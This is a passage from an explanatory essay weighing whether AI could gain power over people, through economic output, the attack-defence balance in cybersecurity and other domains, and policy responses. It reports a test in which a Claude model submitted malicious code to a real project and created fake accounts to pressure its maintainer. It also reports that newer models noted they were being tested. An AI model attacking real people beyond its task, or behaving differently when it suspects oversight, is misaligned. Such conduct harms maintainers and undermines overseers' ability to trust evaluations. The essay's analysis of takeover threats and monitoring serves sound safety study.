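Whether there is a ceiling depends entirely on the sign of ρ, and nobody has measured ρ directly. Kording and Marinescu take their value for ρ from studies of how easily machines replace workers in American factories. Their value for τ is illustrative, and the ceiling falls from 32 to 4.8 as τ rises from 0.1 to 0.35, the range they try.

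The model measures the output of the whole economy, regardless of who controls it, so it is more informative about economic growth than about power. An AI that seized existing factories would gain much physical production without building anything, even if total output stayed the same or fell. Better designs can also raise P itself, for example by getting more electricity out of a solar panel. The objection is much stronger against an AI that had to build its own industry from nothing. Epoch AI argues that how fast it could do that depends on how hard each technology is to develop.

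If intelligence has an upper bound, as Chollet holds, and people are already close to it, then the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is impossible, but AIs could still gain a decisive lead over people. The Spanish were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, but they arrived with weapons the Aztecs had never seen. A million AIs that each thought as well as a good engineer, only faster and with perfect memory, could build a similar lead in tools.

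### Does attack or defence gain more?

If both sides have AI, what matters is which side it helps more. Software provides the best data. Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, more than in all of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives the monthly averages, and subtracting the zero-days leaves the flaws that attackers first exploited after their disclosure:

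| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Already disclosed | about 2.5 | about 7 |

Exploited zero-days rose much less than one might have feared, given how many new flaws AI was finding. There were 22 in August 2026, but without that month the year's monthly average would be between nine and ten. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Apart from August, 2026 was therefore running only slightly ahead of the record year, 2023, which averaged about eight a month.

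ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Steve Povolny, a security executive, on two possible reasons. Either AI isn't yet good at finding important zero-days, or governments and brokers are finding many and keeping quiet, which he considers less likely. After the Firefox and Linux results, the first explanation no longer fits the best models, but it may fit the cheaper ones that many attackers use. A third possible reason is that most attackers don't need zero-days.

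Flaws that have already been disclosed are easier to exploit because every fix shows where the problem was. An attacker compares the old version of a program with the new one, looks at the lines that changed and attacks machines that haven't installed the update. This used to be slow. Google found an unprotected server on which an AI system did all of it around the clock without human approval, Hindustan Times reports. Two flaws in a system for managing office printers were disclosed in August, and researchers used AI to build a working attack within a day. Four days after the disclosure, an attacker who was probably using AI was attacking hundreds of organisations.

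AI-found flaws can attract attackers just as quickly. An AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, and one group exploited it within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. Google calls such cases an early indicator, not yet a trend. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

A four-day delay is dangerous mainly because people install updates slowly. If half of the machines still lacking a fix install it every 30 days, an attacker who strikes on day four will find 91% still vulnerable. If half installed it every day instead, only 6% would be. This gap doesn't close as AI gets better at finding flaws, and it could grow as more fixes come out.

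Defenders have some advantages too. They can search their code before they release it, and Google says AI-driven attack tools generate traffic that investigators can spot and sometimes invent targets. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes someone developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented that. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk".

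Other domains have a different balance:

| Domain | What favours attackers | What favours defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One missed flaw can be enough, and fixes reveal old ones | Proofs and good design can rule out whole types of flaw |
| Cryptography | A secret break leaves no trace and opens recorded messages | Longer keys, and ciphers with little structure to exploit |
| Molecules | A new threat can spread before anyone has tested a treatment | Making a molecule takes materials, equipment and skill |
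| Machines | Whoever mass-produces a new weapon first may win quickly | Factories are slow to build and hard to hide |

Cryptography should favour defenders once they have replaced vulnerable systems with sound ones. Molecular design is probably the worst case for defenders. Moderna finalised the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. A perfect designer could have saved two days. Testing, manufacturing and distribution, which superior design helps least, took the rest. An attacker would skip the testing, but would still have to make and spread a weapon.

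A new theorem affects an AI's power over people only through its effect on software, cryptography or design, because mathematics has no attackers or defenders of its own.

### A model that attacked a real project

None of this shows that an AI would misuse its skills without being asked to, but a cybersecurity test in July 2026 provides some evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. Claude submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

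When the institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So it could evidently recognise the harm, at least when asked, but this didn't reliably change what it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

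Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone can't show whether they have become better behaved or behave better when they detect a possible test.

The incident is evidence about misdirected skill, but very little evidence about how far AI is ahead of people, because people can already carry out this kind of attack. Someone using the name Jia Tan did much the same to XZ Utils, a compression tool that many versions of Linux include. Jia Tan spent over two years winning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan then hid a back door in the code. In 2024 an engineer from outside the project noticed that logins had become half a second slower, investigated patiently, and found the back door, which was enough to stop the attack.

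The incident also poses a problem for Barak and Edelman's distinction, because Claude was working on a limited task and still did something its developer condemned. They accept that AI with short-term goals can be dangerous, and claim only that it wouldn't pursue a takeover. But if people are to rely on such AIs for defence, the AIs must be honest on short tasks too.

### Where to put the effort

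Restricted release makes most sense for someone who expects attackers to gain more than defenders at first. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that its partners could repair their software first. This advantage lasts only until rivals catch up. Restricting the best model also can't stop attackers for whom a worse one is good enough. The FBI says that criminals using ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit, mostly connected it to cheap Chinese models, partly because these had no visible guardrails when a request was presented as security testing.

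Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in making society resilient than in keeping AI out of the wrong hands. Barak and Edelman also favour hardening software, and suggest that people could use AI to write far more code that is formally verified. They point out that this would protect against human criminals too, so it would be worthwhile even if no AI ever turns hostile. Given the exploitation figures, faster updates seem a sensible place to start. India's cybersecurity agency asks organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours, where feasible, if attackers are already exploiting those flaws. Many of the French supermarkets' refrigeration controllers were too old to receive updates, so using AI to find their flaws won't help until someone replaces the hardware.

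If physical inputs are the bottleneck, as Kording and Marinescu argue, then laboratories, factories and data centres are good places to monitor, because an AI can't hide something as large as a steelworks, even though it can copy software in seconds. Computing power is also worth monitoring if, as Barak and Edelman expect, AI improves mainly through more of it. Such monitoring would do little against an AI that took over existing facilities, and nothing against one that secretly broke a cipher.

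Yudkowsky and Soares think that all such defences would fail against a superintelligence, because nobody can harden a system against attacks that no one has imagined. They think everything depends on *alignment*, making sure that the AI's aims are compatible with human survival, and they don't think anyone knows how to do that. They therefore want an international ban on building more capable AI, strict enough that nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. A reader who doubts that a break-in would lead to lasting control will think this far too drastic, but could still want more work on alignment after the Mythos 5 test, because defences against hostile AI increasingly rely on other AIs, which must be aligned too.
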